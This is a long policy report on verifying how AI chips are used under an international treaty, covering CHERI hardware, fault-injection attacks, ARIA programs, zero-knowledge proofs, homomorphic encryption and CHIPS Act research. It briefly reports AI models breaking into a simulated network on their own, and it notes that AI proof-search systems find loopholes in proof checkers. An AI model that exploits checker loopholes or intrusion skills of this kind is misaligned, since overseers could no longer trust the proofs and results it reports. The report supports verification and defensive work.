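The contest had about a 77% chance of missing a flaw that takes 50,000 hours to find. A state team of 100 people working for a year would put in about 200,000 hours and have only a 2% chance of missing it. The contest's real chance of missing the flaw was higher than 77%, because its participants divided their time among several designs.

AI has made this gap wider. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The models did original security research in the process, and the median cost for the newer one was $168. The network had no active defenders, and breaking into a network is different from finding flaws in a new processor. But attackers can now buy a lot of skilled work for little money, so a result from 2020 is weak evidence of how well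 a design would resist attack today.

The sponsors of a new contest would have to give participants the best available AI models, report how much computing they used, and repeat the contest as the models improved. Designers can use the same models to find flaws before manufacture. Unlike the contest's results, the proofs about the CHERI architecture will hold however capable attackers become, but they don't cover attacks on anything outside the architecture.

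### What memory safety could do for a verifier

CHERI is well suited to a guarantee processor. The processor's firmware would have to read messages and measurements from equipment that the operator controls, and an operator who wanted to cheat could try millions of malformed inputs. CHERI would block many of the attacks that use such inputs. It could also protect the owner's secrets, because the processor could give the verifier's checking program a read-only capability for the few values it needs, with no access to the model weights or the signing key.

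The chips now available could do only part of the work. ICENI could sign records, but it would be about 20,000 times too slow to recheck an accelerator's work. It runs at 250 MHz and performs roughly one operation per clock cycle. For an accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Petrie and Aarne's target of 1/192 of its computing power is about 5 × 10¹² operations a second.

CHERI checks whether a program may use a certain piece of memory, so it would do little for the accelerator's arithmetic units, which multiply large matrices. A banned training run would pass that check as easily as inference. CHERI could help protect the small processors that manage the accelerator, but it would not record what the accelerator had computed.

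It also was not designed to resist an owner who attacks the hardware. Schreyer notes that both the CHERI specification and Arm's security goals for Morello leave out physical attacks. Schreyer used an emulator to test what would happen if someone caused faults in a CHERI processor, as a voltage glitch might, by flipping a chosen bit in a capability or skipping a chosen check. Flipping a bit could widen a capability's limits so that a buffer overflow worked again. Schreyer carried out four kinds of attack, including buffer overflows and use-after-free, and each needed only one or two faults.

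Those numbers are a minimum, because an attacker with a real chip would have to hit the right bit or instruction at the right moment. CHERI still made the attacks harder, since none of them worked without a fault. Schreyer suggests adding error-correcting codes to the memory that holds capabilities, protecting the capabilities' contents with authentication codes, and running important checks twice. These measures could make a glitch less likely to succeed, but an owner who opened the package and read the signing key from the circuits would not need to cause a memory error. The guarantee processor would therefore still need a tamper-responsive enclosure.

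## What has Britain's ARIA funded that bears on chip verification?

Digital Security by Design, which paid for Morello, started with a technology that researchers had already been developing for years. ARIA usually starts earlier and takes more risk. Like DARPA, it hires program directors and lets them choose what to pursue. Its programs range from £10 million to £100 million, according to its *Funding* page. It also gives grants of up to £500,000, called opportunity seeds, for research outside the programs.

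Experts review each proposal, but the director assembles the set of projects and justifies the choice internally. Directors stay in contact with the teams and can step in for critical decisions. ARIA also accepts a high failure rate. On its home page, *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*, ARIA writes of the people it funds: "many will fail to meet their target".

Three of ARIA's programs bear on chip verification. Scaling Trust is about agreements between AI agents, Safeguarded AI is about mathematical proofs, and Scaling Compute is about cheaper hardware.

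### Agreements between AI agents

ARIA's Scaling Trust program has £49.8 million to develop tools that let AI agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) make deals with agents they don't trust. For example, a delivery vehicle's agent might pay residents' agents a small fee for driving down their street. The program pays for open-source tools, fundamental research and an "Arena", where agents compete to complete tasks without breaking their users' security rules.

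Two such agents are in much the same position as a prover and a verifier. In the program's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), its director Alex Obadia and the cryptographer Nicola Greco describe "credible commitments", which let an agent verifiably bind itself to a future action. In one of their examples, an agent proves that it has erased data from its memory. An inspector might want similar proof from an accelerator, because the flexHEG method of counting operations begins by clearing stored data.

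Obadia and Greco compare secure hardware with cryptography that can compute on encrypted data or prove that a computation was correct. They consider the hardware practical today but think its security guarantees are weaker, citing a paper on extracting secrets from a 40-nanometer chip with a focused ion beam. They would use secure hardware when little money is at stake or as one of several layers of defense. For higher stakes they prefer cryptography, if users can accept the extra computation. An AI treaty would have very high stakes, so their advice implies that a verifier should not rely on secure hardware alone.

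The thesis also proposes research on "cyber-physical security primitives", basic security methods that depend on physical or biological properties. Obadia and Greco ask how an agent could tell that a sensor reading is authentic, or that a factory made something the way it claims. A treaty inspector would have the same questions about a power sensor on an accelerator and the factory that made the chip. In a set of answers for applicants, also titled *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA said that hardware security was in scope and that it was interested in tamper-resistant hardware. It expected the technologies to start at about TRL 3 to 5 and wanted to bring them to TRL 7.

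The program has so far funded much less hardware than this suggests. ARIA's *Funded projects* page names seven tooling teams and describes two theory teams. The table lists the work closest to hardware, along with a short preparatory project and an opportunity seed from the same research area.

| Work | Who | Possible use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes for AI agents in trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) | One or more of the tooling teams | Could run checking software, but relies on existing secure chips |
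| Physical watermarking | Amanda Prorok, University of Cambridge | Puts a hidden mark in a robot's movements to certify how it is controlled, with no direct use for chips |
| Manufacturing data | The company Matta | Gives other teams data from automated manufacturing, but not specifically from chip factories |
| Survey of verifiable supply-chain data (completed) | Martin Kleppmann, University of Cambridge | Could help with provenance records |
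| Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification (seed) | Universities of Manchester and Birmingham | Might help prove that hardware runs an AI model correctly |

The seed's researchers are probably trying to prove properties of an AI system, not to find out what a chip's owner is using it for, although the seed's title sounds close to treaty verification. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* page describes the group of seeds that includes this one as mathematical approaches to verifying, understanding and controlling AI systems.

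None of this work appears to include a new secure chip or a tamper-responsive enclosure. The grants would also be small for developing either, since the largest available for fundamental research is £3 million, about half of what the US Defense Department expects to spend on developing one security-hardened chiplet.

ARIA could still add hardware projects, since it reviews new applications every quarter and plans another call in mid-2027. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, one question in a separate call for opportunity seeds is whether soft materials that change shape could record changes in their surroundings and provide security without a chip. If that worked, it might lead to a new kind of tamper-evident seal.

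### Cheaper proofs

Safeguarded AI has a larger budget, £59 million, and is more useful to a verifier. The program aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. Its main method is formal verification, which uses computer-checked proofs, like those for Morello, to show that a design meets a precise specification.

Such proofs have been too expensive for most products. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, 5,000 lines of firmware for a guarantee processor would take about 15 person-years. Any later change to the firmware could also require changes to the proof.

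AI can do much of this work. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. AI has improved considerably since then, so current figures are probably higher. But the models received a finished specification for each task, so the benchmark did not test whether they could write a correct specification themselves.

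Suppose a guarantee processor has to count its accelerator's operations. Two rival states could check the design of the counter like this:

1. Engineers from both states agree on a specification. The count must always equal the number of operations since the last reset.
2. A design team writes the RTL for a 64-bit counter.
3. An AI system looks for a proof that the RTL always meets the specification. No valid proof exists, because a 64-bit counter returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would take only about five hours.
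4. The team changes the design to 96 bits, which would last about 2.5 million years, and both states accept that limit. The AI system then finds a proof.
5. Each state runs the proof through its own proof checker, a small program that confirms that each step follows from the previous ones.

A one-hour test of the 64-bit counter would have missed the mistake. The states have to trust the proof checker, but not the AI system or the design team, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. ARIA's call includes verifying proof checkers, because AI systems that search for proofs will also find loopholes in the software that checks them. A government could also search for such loopholes deliberately to get its rival to accept a false proof.

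Faster proofs might help most with firmware updates. Under the flexHEG design, several states have to sign new firmware before a guarantee processor installs it. If a proof took days rather than years, they could ask for a new one with every update instead of having to choose between delaying a security fix and signing code that nobody had fully verified.

ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down through the compiled program and the processor's instruction set, and eventually to RTL. It says this isn't feasible with existing tools, partly because engineers usually describe instruction sets in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. A small guarantee processor with a formally described instruction set could avoid some of this difficulty. The Cambridge team's formal model of Morello shows that even a large processor can be described this way.

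### What a proof leaves out

ARIA limits its claims to what it calls "pure cyber", attacks that work by sending data to a system. It excludes supply-chain compromise, physical side channels, misconfiguration and social engineering, and recommends other defenses against them. This scope is sensible for a program about network attacks, but it leaves out much of a treaty verifier's threat model.

Like the proofs for Morello, a proof about RTL doesn't cover the manufactured chip, so inspectors would still need to compare sample chips with the design. The proof would make that comparison more useful, because a match would mean that the chip follows a design both sides had verified. Without the proof, a match shows only that the factory made what the designers sent, including any mistakes.

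The proof also depends on a simplified model of physics. In RTL, a bit changes only when the logic changes it. In a physical chip, a voltage glitch can change a bit at other times, so the chip can violate a property that was proved for its design.

The hardest problem may be the specification. Engineers could prove that a processor correctly counts every operation the accelerator reports, even if the accelerator doesn't report every operation. If the specification covered only 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, an operator could train in 8-bit arithmetic without adding to the count, and the proof would still be valid. Experts from each state would have to check the specification for such gaps themselves.

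### The cybersecurity call

ARIA set aside £20 million for the 2026 call. It wanted to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build security software and prove its key properties. An independent "red team" would try to break what they built. Work was to run from September 1, 2026 to November 2027. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams would build and verify for six weeks, the red team would attack for one, and everyone would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

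This arrangement would suit a guarantee processor. The red team looks for mistakes in the specification and assumptions as well as in the code, and can watch the blue teams work. ARIA also requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, though they may keep the software private. For a treaty, they would have to share the software too, at least with the other side's inspectors.

All six of ARIA's example targets are software, such as a server for encrypted web connections, but one is quite close to the flexHEG design. It is a checkpoint that every output of an AI system must pass through, with a proof that no other route exists. An interlock on an accelerator's data path would need the same property in hardware. The call also mentions boot and attestation chains as suitable components, so a team could apply to verify the code that produces a chip's reports.

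If the work began on time, the first cycle ended in late October. ARIA does not seem to have published any results yet.

### Hardware without security tests

ARIA's Scaling Compute program, launched in 2024, funds new kinds of AI hardware. Its director, Suraj Bramhavar, set a goal of making large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), the program initially funded 12 projects on new ways of computing, connections between chips, and software that models the performance, power use and cost of whole systems.

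ARIA then put £50 million into the Scaling Inference Lab, which the nonprofit CommonAI runs. The lab installs unproven technologies in full racks, runs real AI workloads on them and compares them with commercial systems. It plans a new experimental rack every six months. One cluster tests older and cheaper GPUs, another combines different types of accelerators, and a third uses optical switches.

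The lab does not appear to test security. ARIA's account covers speed, power and cost, but not attestation or tamper resistance. The lab would still be a good place to measure how much an interlock slows a rack down, because it already has the workloads and commercial systems for comparison.

Some of the technologies could make verification harder. In a rack with several types of accelerators, an operator could move banned work to the type with the weakest security. Optical circuit switches redirect light without reading the data it carries, so a verifier would have to monitor traffic at the network cards instead of in the switch.

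The 1,000-fold goal could cause a bigger problem by making secret data centers easier to hide. If power use fell as much as cost, 10 kilowatts could do the work of a data center that now needs 10 megawatts. Satellites can usually find a 10-megawatt data center, but 10 kilowatts of computers would fit in an ordinary building. ARIA may well miss this goal, but even a tenfold improvement would make secret facilities harder to find.

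### The UK AI Hardware Plan

The British government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, sets out more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment in AI hardware. Of that, £18 million, less than 2%, is for a Hardware Security R&D Programme meant to help turn research into commercial products, particularly in memory security. The plan repeatedly promotes CHERI. It treats security as protection for users and as a market for British companies, and does not appear to propose any way for an outsider to verify how someone uses AI chips.

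In December, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced that the security program would pay lowRISC to run a Secure Hardware Lab, which is meant to help British companies make technologies that resist cyberattacks. It also announced another £25 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, more than the whole security program will receive.

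lowRISC is a good choice from a verifier's point of view. It governs the OpenTitan project and has experience with open-source security chips. Its government-backed COSMIC project is developing an open-source block that designers can build into larger chips to manage keys and authentication, as *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave* describes. A guarantee processor would need a similar block.

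The government may have more influence as a customer. It plans to spend £400 million on specialized chips for a national supercomputer, and the plan says public buyers can set expectations for security. If it required those chips to provide attestation reports that outsiders could check, several manufacturers would have a reason to build the feature.

### ARIA and flexHEG

People sometimes associate ARIA with flexHEG because two people who developed the idea have worked there. David Dalrymple, who came up with it, was the program director of Safeguarded AI in 2024. Nora Ammann, who helped develop it, was then the program's technical specialist and later its director. She is listed as director of the cybersecurity call on ARIA's current list of funding calls, but another ARIA page describes her as the program's former director.

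Their support for flexHEG doesn't commit ARIA to building it. ARIA commissioned the three 2025 papers on the design, but its published project lists don't seem to include anyone building a guarantee processor or attacking a prototype. Obadia and Greco thank Dalrymple and Ammann in the Scaling Trust thesis, but its examples are about commerce and privacy, and ARIA told applicants that Scaling Trust is "not an AI safety programme".

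ARIA may be able to afford to go further. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG functions to existing machines would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is about the budget of an ordinary ARIA program. A director would still have to choose this work as a goal.

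## Can cryptography prove what a chip computed?

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust secure hardware, as Obadia and Greco suggest, but it requires much more computation. DARPA started two programs to reduce this overhead. Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE) worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE) funded chips that speed up fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which computes on data while it stays encrypted.

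A zero-knowledge proof can cover one particular computation, such as a test of a secret AI model, whereas the formal proofs that ARIA funds cover a whole design. Remote attestation needs much less computation to support a claim about what a chip ran, but the verifier has to trust the chip that signs the report.

### A small zero-knowledge proof

Suppose a prover knows a secret number *x* for which 5ˣ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The secret is 6, since 5⁶ = 15,625 = 23 × 679 + 8. The prover can demonstrate this knowledge without revealing the 6:

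1. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends the verifier the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals the 3, and the verifier checks that 5³ leaves 10.
4. On tails, the prover reveals the sum 3 + 6 = 9. The verifier checks that 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8, which is 11.

A cheater can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so fails half the time. A cheater's chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random number, is about one in a million. In each round, the verifier learns only the random number or its sum with the secret. The prover adds the two as if on a clock with 22 hours, so the sum looks random too. Real systems use far larger numbers, because anyone could find a secret this small by trying every possibility.

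### What SIEVE achieved

DARPA's *SIEVE* page says the zero-knowledge proofs already used in cryptocurrencies did not necessarily scale to more complex statements. DOT&E's *SIEVE*, a summary on the website of the Pentagon's testing office, gives the target as statements with billions of gates, the elementary steps of a computation.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020) reports contracts of $12.6 million for the software company Galois and $8.5 million for the first phase of Stealth Software's work. SRI also took part.

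One of DARPA's examples was a researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software. Publishing the flaw could help attackers, but the company might ignore a private warning. DARPA suggested that the researcher could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it.

Two of the benchmarks on Galois' *SIEVE* page became roughly ten times faster. The one for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took 2 days and 23 hours in April 2022 and 7 hours and 45 minutes in March 2024. The one for the video software FFmpeg fell from 1 hour and 47 minutes to about 10 minutes over three years. These results are of little use for estimating how much computation proofs for AI would need, because a neural network does far more arithmetic than the code that triggers a typical software flaw.

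### How to prove what a neural network computed

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual method and measured six systems that use versions of it. In outline:

1. The prover converts the model's numbers to integers and publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The prover runs the model and keeps every intermediate value.
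3. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a billion terms need about 30. The verifier sends a random number in each round, which makes a false claim very likely to fail.
4. Some functions are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover shows that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.
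5. The verifier checks the resulting proof, often within seconds.

The prover does most of the computation. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic on integers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fits on one GPU only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

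Xia and colleagues compared the time needed to prove a computation with the time needed to run it normally on the same machine. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Work proved | Input | Proving time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of inference | 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | 341× |
| One layer of inference | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 249× |
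| One fine-tuning step | 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000× |
| One fine-tuning step | 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100× |

The developers of the fine-tuning system had reported a slowdown of only about 1,000×. Their proving times were fairly close to the new measurements, at up to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model compared with 327 seconds. Most of the gap in slowdown seems to come from the two groups' different assumptions about how long an ordinary step should take.

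The computing power needed to prove inference may be falling sharply. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that as of August 12, the company had not said which proof system it used, so outsiders could not check whether a false proof might pass. A treaty verifier would have to insist on knowing the proof system.

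### The bill for a frontier training run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, use Meta's Llama 3.1 as their example of a large training run. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They assume a budget of $100 million. With the highest slowdown in the table, proving the whole run would cost

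$100 million × 11,100 = $1.11 trillion.

If each H100 achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the original run would take about 67 days. Generating the proof on the same cluster would take about 2,000 years.

This is a rough estimate, because the slowdown comes from a much smaller model on one older GPU. The proof also covered LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. At the developers' figure of 1,000×, the bill would be $100 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 500,000× from Baker and colleagues, which would raise the bill to $50 trillion.

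To add only 10% to the cost of training, proofs would have to become about 110,000 times cheaper than in the $1.11 trillion case. Specialized hardware could provide part of that reduction. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for accelerating proofs, but only three had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were all of an older type used mainly for images. One design made sumcheck, which is one part of a proof, almost eight times faster, but the whole proof became at most 1.64 times faster because the other parts were as slow as before.

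### Proving a random sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the verifier doesn't need a proof of the whole run. In their design, the developer publishes commitments to the training plan, the data and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs commit to intermediate results at every step. Once those commitments are fixed, the auditor picks some of them at random, and the developer has to prove that the corresponding calculations were correct.

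The auditor would check 4,605 randomly chosen entries in a table of results. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10⁻²⁰ (0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵). But if only 0.01% were wrong, the auditor would miss them 63% of the time. The method is therefore much better at detecting a different training run than a small, carefully placed change.

Even with this sampling, a proof of one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving all of a run's 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion. The plan is to prove ten full steps and make about 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total.

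The developer would also have to make training exactly repeatable, so that a recalculated result matches the original commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. They estimate that the whole system would add about 2–10% to the cost of training and could reach a deployable proof of concept in about three years.

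Nobody has built the proposed system, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that a chip correctly ran backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, in the floating-point arithmetic GPUs use. The paper calls for a demonstration on a model with at least a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If that is impossible, the system would need a redesign.

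A similar shortcut for inference already runs quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The new method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along selected paths through the network. But the verifier sees some of the weights, which a government may not accept.

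*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also relies on random samples. It proposes examining them in facilities with no outside network connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) keeps data private rather than proving what a chip computed. Someone can process the data without being able to read it, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result.

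Suppose the secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), add a small even number and a multiple of 101. A 1 could become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a 0 could become 0 + 4 + 404 = 408. To decrypt, divide by 101. An odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0.

A computer that doesn't know the key can still add and multiply these numbers. Their sum, 1,122, leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 + 0. Their product, 291,312, leaves a remainder of 28 and decrypts to 0, the correct answer for 1 × 0. Programmers can build any computation from additions and multiplications of bits.

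But the remainders grow. If the computer multiplies the product by 714 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196. That is more than 101, so it wraps around to 95, and a result that should be 0 decrypts to 1. Practical systems have to refresh the encrypted numbers before this happens, which takes a lot of computation. Encryption also makes the data much larger. In this example, it turned a single bit into a ten-bit number.

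### DPRIVE and Intel's Heracles chip

DARPA announced the DPRIVE teams in March 2021, led by Intel, Galois, SRI and Duality Technologies. Its program manager, Tom Rondeau, said a computation that takes a millisecond on a laptop would take weeks on a server using fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). At two weeks, the computation would be about 1.2 billion times slower. According to DOT&E's *DPRIVE* (2023), the program aimed to bring FHE within a factor of ten of the speed of ordinary computing.

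Working with Microsoft, Intel aimed to cut the processing time of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) by a factor of 100,000, according to MSSP Alert's *Intel, Microsoft Partner for Fully Homomorphic Encryption Development*. Intel demonstrated the resulting chip, Heracles, at a conference in February 2026. 3DTested's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip performed FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor.

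In one demonstration, Heracles checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds on the server processor. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes instead of 17 days, according to daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*. Several smaller companies, including Niobium Microsystems, are developing rival chips.

Heracles is a large advance, but it fell well short of a 100,000-fold gain. DARPA measured progress against unencrypted computing, and Intel does not seem to have published that comparison. If Rondeau's example were typical, even a 5,547-fold improvement would leave FHE about 200,000 times slower than a laptop. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as a proof of concept.

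Intel had planned to measure its progress on AI training and inference, but public reports don't appear to include those results. Even if a chip met DARPA's goal, the remaining tenfold slowdown would turn a $100 million training run into a $1 billion one. FHE is therefore more plausible for short tests of a finished model than for training.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Zero-knowledge proofs also take much less computation for tests than for training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that would let an inspector test a model whose weights stay secret. The two sides first agree on the model's architecture and the scoring rule. The owner then publishes a commitment to the weights. The inspector chooses the test passages only after that, so the owner can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the owner runs the test and proves the score.

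One estimate of the proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token passage is 131 seconds on one A100. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. At that speed, a test with 1,000 passages would take about 36 hours on one GPU, which would be easily manageable under a treaty. The estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete system could be slower.

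The score measures how well the model predicts a given text. Tests of dangerous abilities often require a model to write long answers or use tools, which would take more work to prove. The owner could also commit to a harmless model and keep the dangerous one out of the test. Xia and colleagues describe a related trick, in which someone produces a valid proof for a large model whose weights were chosen so that it does no more useful computation than a small one.

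In the method of Liang and colleagues, the owner sees the test passages, so an inspector with classified questions about weapons might prefer fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). The inspector would encrypt the questions, the owner would run the model on the encrypted questions, and only the inspector could read the answers. Researchers have applied FHE to language models, although *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that it adds significant overhead. FHE alone would also not prove which model the owner had used.

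### Computation that nobody declared

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a declared computation, but it can't rule out undeclared ones. An operator could prove every step of a permitted training run and still run a banned one on other chips, or on the same chips a month later.

The proof doesn't show which chips did the permitted work. An operator could do that work in a secret data center while the declared cluster did banned work. An inspector who subtracted the proven operations from the declared cluster's capacity would then wrongly conclude that the cluster had been busy with permitted work.

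Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore attach a recording device to the cables between servers. The developer would have to prove that the declared training run produced the recorded traffic. If the cluster performed more training steps than declared, the device would record extra exchanges. But it would miss traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

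## What did the CHIPS Act research institutions do about security?

Inspectors would also need a way, accepted by both sides, to test that a recorder on a cluster's cables is genuine and unaltered. In 2021 Congress told the Commerce Department to support research on closely related tests. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the department $11 billion for chip research and $39 billion for factories. By mid-2026 the department had canceled most of its early research awards, and little of the security work seems to have started.

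The U.S. Code's *Advanced microelectronics research and development* required the department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) to research and prototype advanced chips. Congress wanted the center to emphasize packaging and testing, materials analysis, automated maintenance of chipmaking machines, and "metrology for security and supply chain verification". The center also had to set up an investment fund for startups, and the fund's goals included the same kind of metrology.

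### What better measurement could do for an inspector

Chipmakers depend on metrology, the science of measurement, to check that materials are pure and that tiny features are the right size. Metrology also covers whether two instruments give the same result. A NIST slide deck (2023) showed one network component measured on two different oscilloscopes and put the cost of wrongly rejected parts at $200 million a year.

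Rival states would have a similar problem. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each examine a sample of the same guarantee processor. The American laboratory finds nothing wrong, but the Chinese one reports 15 altered cells. The discrepancy could come from tampering, dirt or different software.

The laboratories could find out more by each inspecting a reference chip of the same size that contains 100 known alterations. Suppose the American laboratory finds 70 of them and raises no false alarms, while the Chinese one finds 98 and raises 14 false alarms. Their disagreement over the guarantee processor would then be no surprise, because the American laboratory could easily have missed real changes and most of the Chinese laboratory's 15 reports could be mistakes. Both sides would know to look at those 15 places again with a better microscope.

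Tests on a reference chip would also produce public detection rates, which DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programs never provided. Similar standards for probes that measure electrical current could help two states agree on whether a chip's power use looks like training.

However, Congress intended the center to strengthen the domestic supply chain. The law requires agencies to protect the resulting intellectual property from foreign adversaries, but a treaty test would have to be open enough for the other side to repeat. Under another part of the law, published on govinfo, members of an international chip fund should harmonize their "verification processes" for exports to countries considered security risks. That clause is about trade among allies and does not provide for two rivals to inspect each other's chips.

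### The four research programs

The CHIPS Act's $11 billion for research was for four programs. The law explicitly required only one of them, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, to work on security metrology, but the other three could also have helped an inspector.

| Program | Main early funding | Possible use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | $7.4 billion for its operator, Natcast | Tests for altered or fake chips |
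| National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program | Three awards of $100 million | Ways to join a guarantee processor to an accelerator |
| Manufacturing USA institute for digital twins | $285 million | Estimates of how many chips a factory could have made |
| NIST's metrology program | 65 internal projects | Better imaging, reference samples and standards |

NIST published the most detailed security plans. Its *Metrology Gaps in the Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2023) lists seven "grand challenges", based largely on workshops with industry and universities. The seventh is the security and provenance of chips. NIST proposed formal threat models, independent checks of products, ways to detect the triggers of malicious circuits, and common test structures for different laboratories. It also made supply-chain trust one of its ten research priorities.

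The packaging program dealt with techniques for connecting chips closely. A guarantee processor could share a package with its accelerator, which would make it harder for an owner to separate the two or tamper with the link between them. But none of the program's three awards seems to have included tamper protection. Two were for glass or silicon base layers, and the third was for fan-out wafer-level processing, in which manufacturers cut chips apart and embed them in a new wafer for packaging.

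A digital twin is a computer model of a factory or machine that engineers keep up to date with real measurements. The nonprofit Semiconductor Research Corporation ran the institute, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor R&D Programs* (2025) calls SMART USA. The institute expected digital twins to cut development and manufacturing costs by more than 35%. An accurate twin could also help inspectors estimate how many accelerators a factory should have produced, given its supplies and running time, and then look for any missing from the register. The institute does not appear to have planned this use.

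### How the programs came apart

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Semiconductors* (August 2026) that the Commerce Department had canceled awards worth about $7.8 billion, or 71% of the $11 billion. Natcast's $7.4 billion made up most of this, followed by the digital-twin institute's $285 million and one packaging award of $100 million.

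The department had spent only $506.8 million, about 5% of the total. Of that, $347.3 million went to NIST's internal research, $79.2 million to administration, $64.1 million to closing Natcast, and $16.1 million to other recipients. These figures apparently leave out $17.3 million that the department paid to the digital-twin institute.

None of the Natcast projects that GAO describes was about security, although an earlier agreement for the center, NIST's *NSTC Consortium Agreement*, quotes the legal duty on security metrology. Before it closed, Natcast had signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members, written a strategic plan, and chosen sites for three research facilities. One, in New York, was to receive up to $825 million to give researchers access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on advanced chips.

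Commerce Secretary Lutnick canceled the award in a letter to Natcast on August 25, 2025 (Lutnick 2025). He relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which lets an agency create a corporation to act on its behalf only if a law specifically allows it. The CHIPS Act required the department to establish the center but did not mention a corporation to run it.

Natcast was formally a private nonprofit, so Lutnick also had to argue that the department had created it. He pointed out that officials had picked the committee that chose its board and written a 250-page guide to setting it up. The guide included draft bylaws that Natcast adopted almost unchanged. Lutnick concluded that every agreement between Natcast and the department was void. He also objected that the main agreement, signed four days before President Trump took office, made Natcast the center's operator for ten years and limited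 the government's power to end the arrangement. In a Commerce Department press release, he called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund".

The Justice Department agreed that Natcast's creation was illegal, though it had informally suggested the opposite to the Biden administration. It now says its earlier reasoning was wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, interviewed five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it in government. One former adviser said Natcast's independence was meant to protect long-term research from changes in annual government funding. The interviewees' roles gave them reasons to defend Natcast, but the concern is serious for verification because a treaty might need the same tests and reference samples for decades. If the treaty relied on one country's national center, a new administration could close the center and leave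 inspectors without them.

The department terminated the digital-twin institute's award in December 2025, and officials told GAO that it did not fit the administration's priorities. The institute stopped work two months later without a legal dispute.

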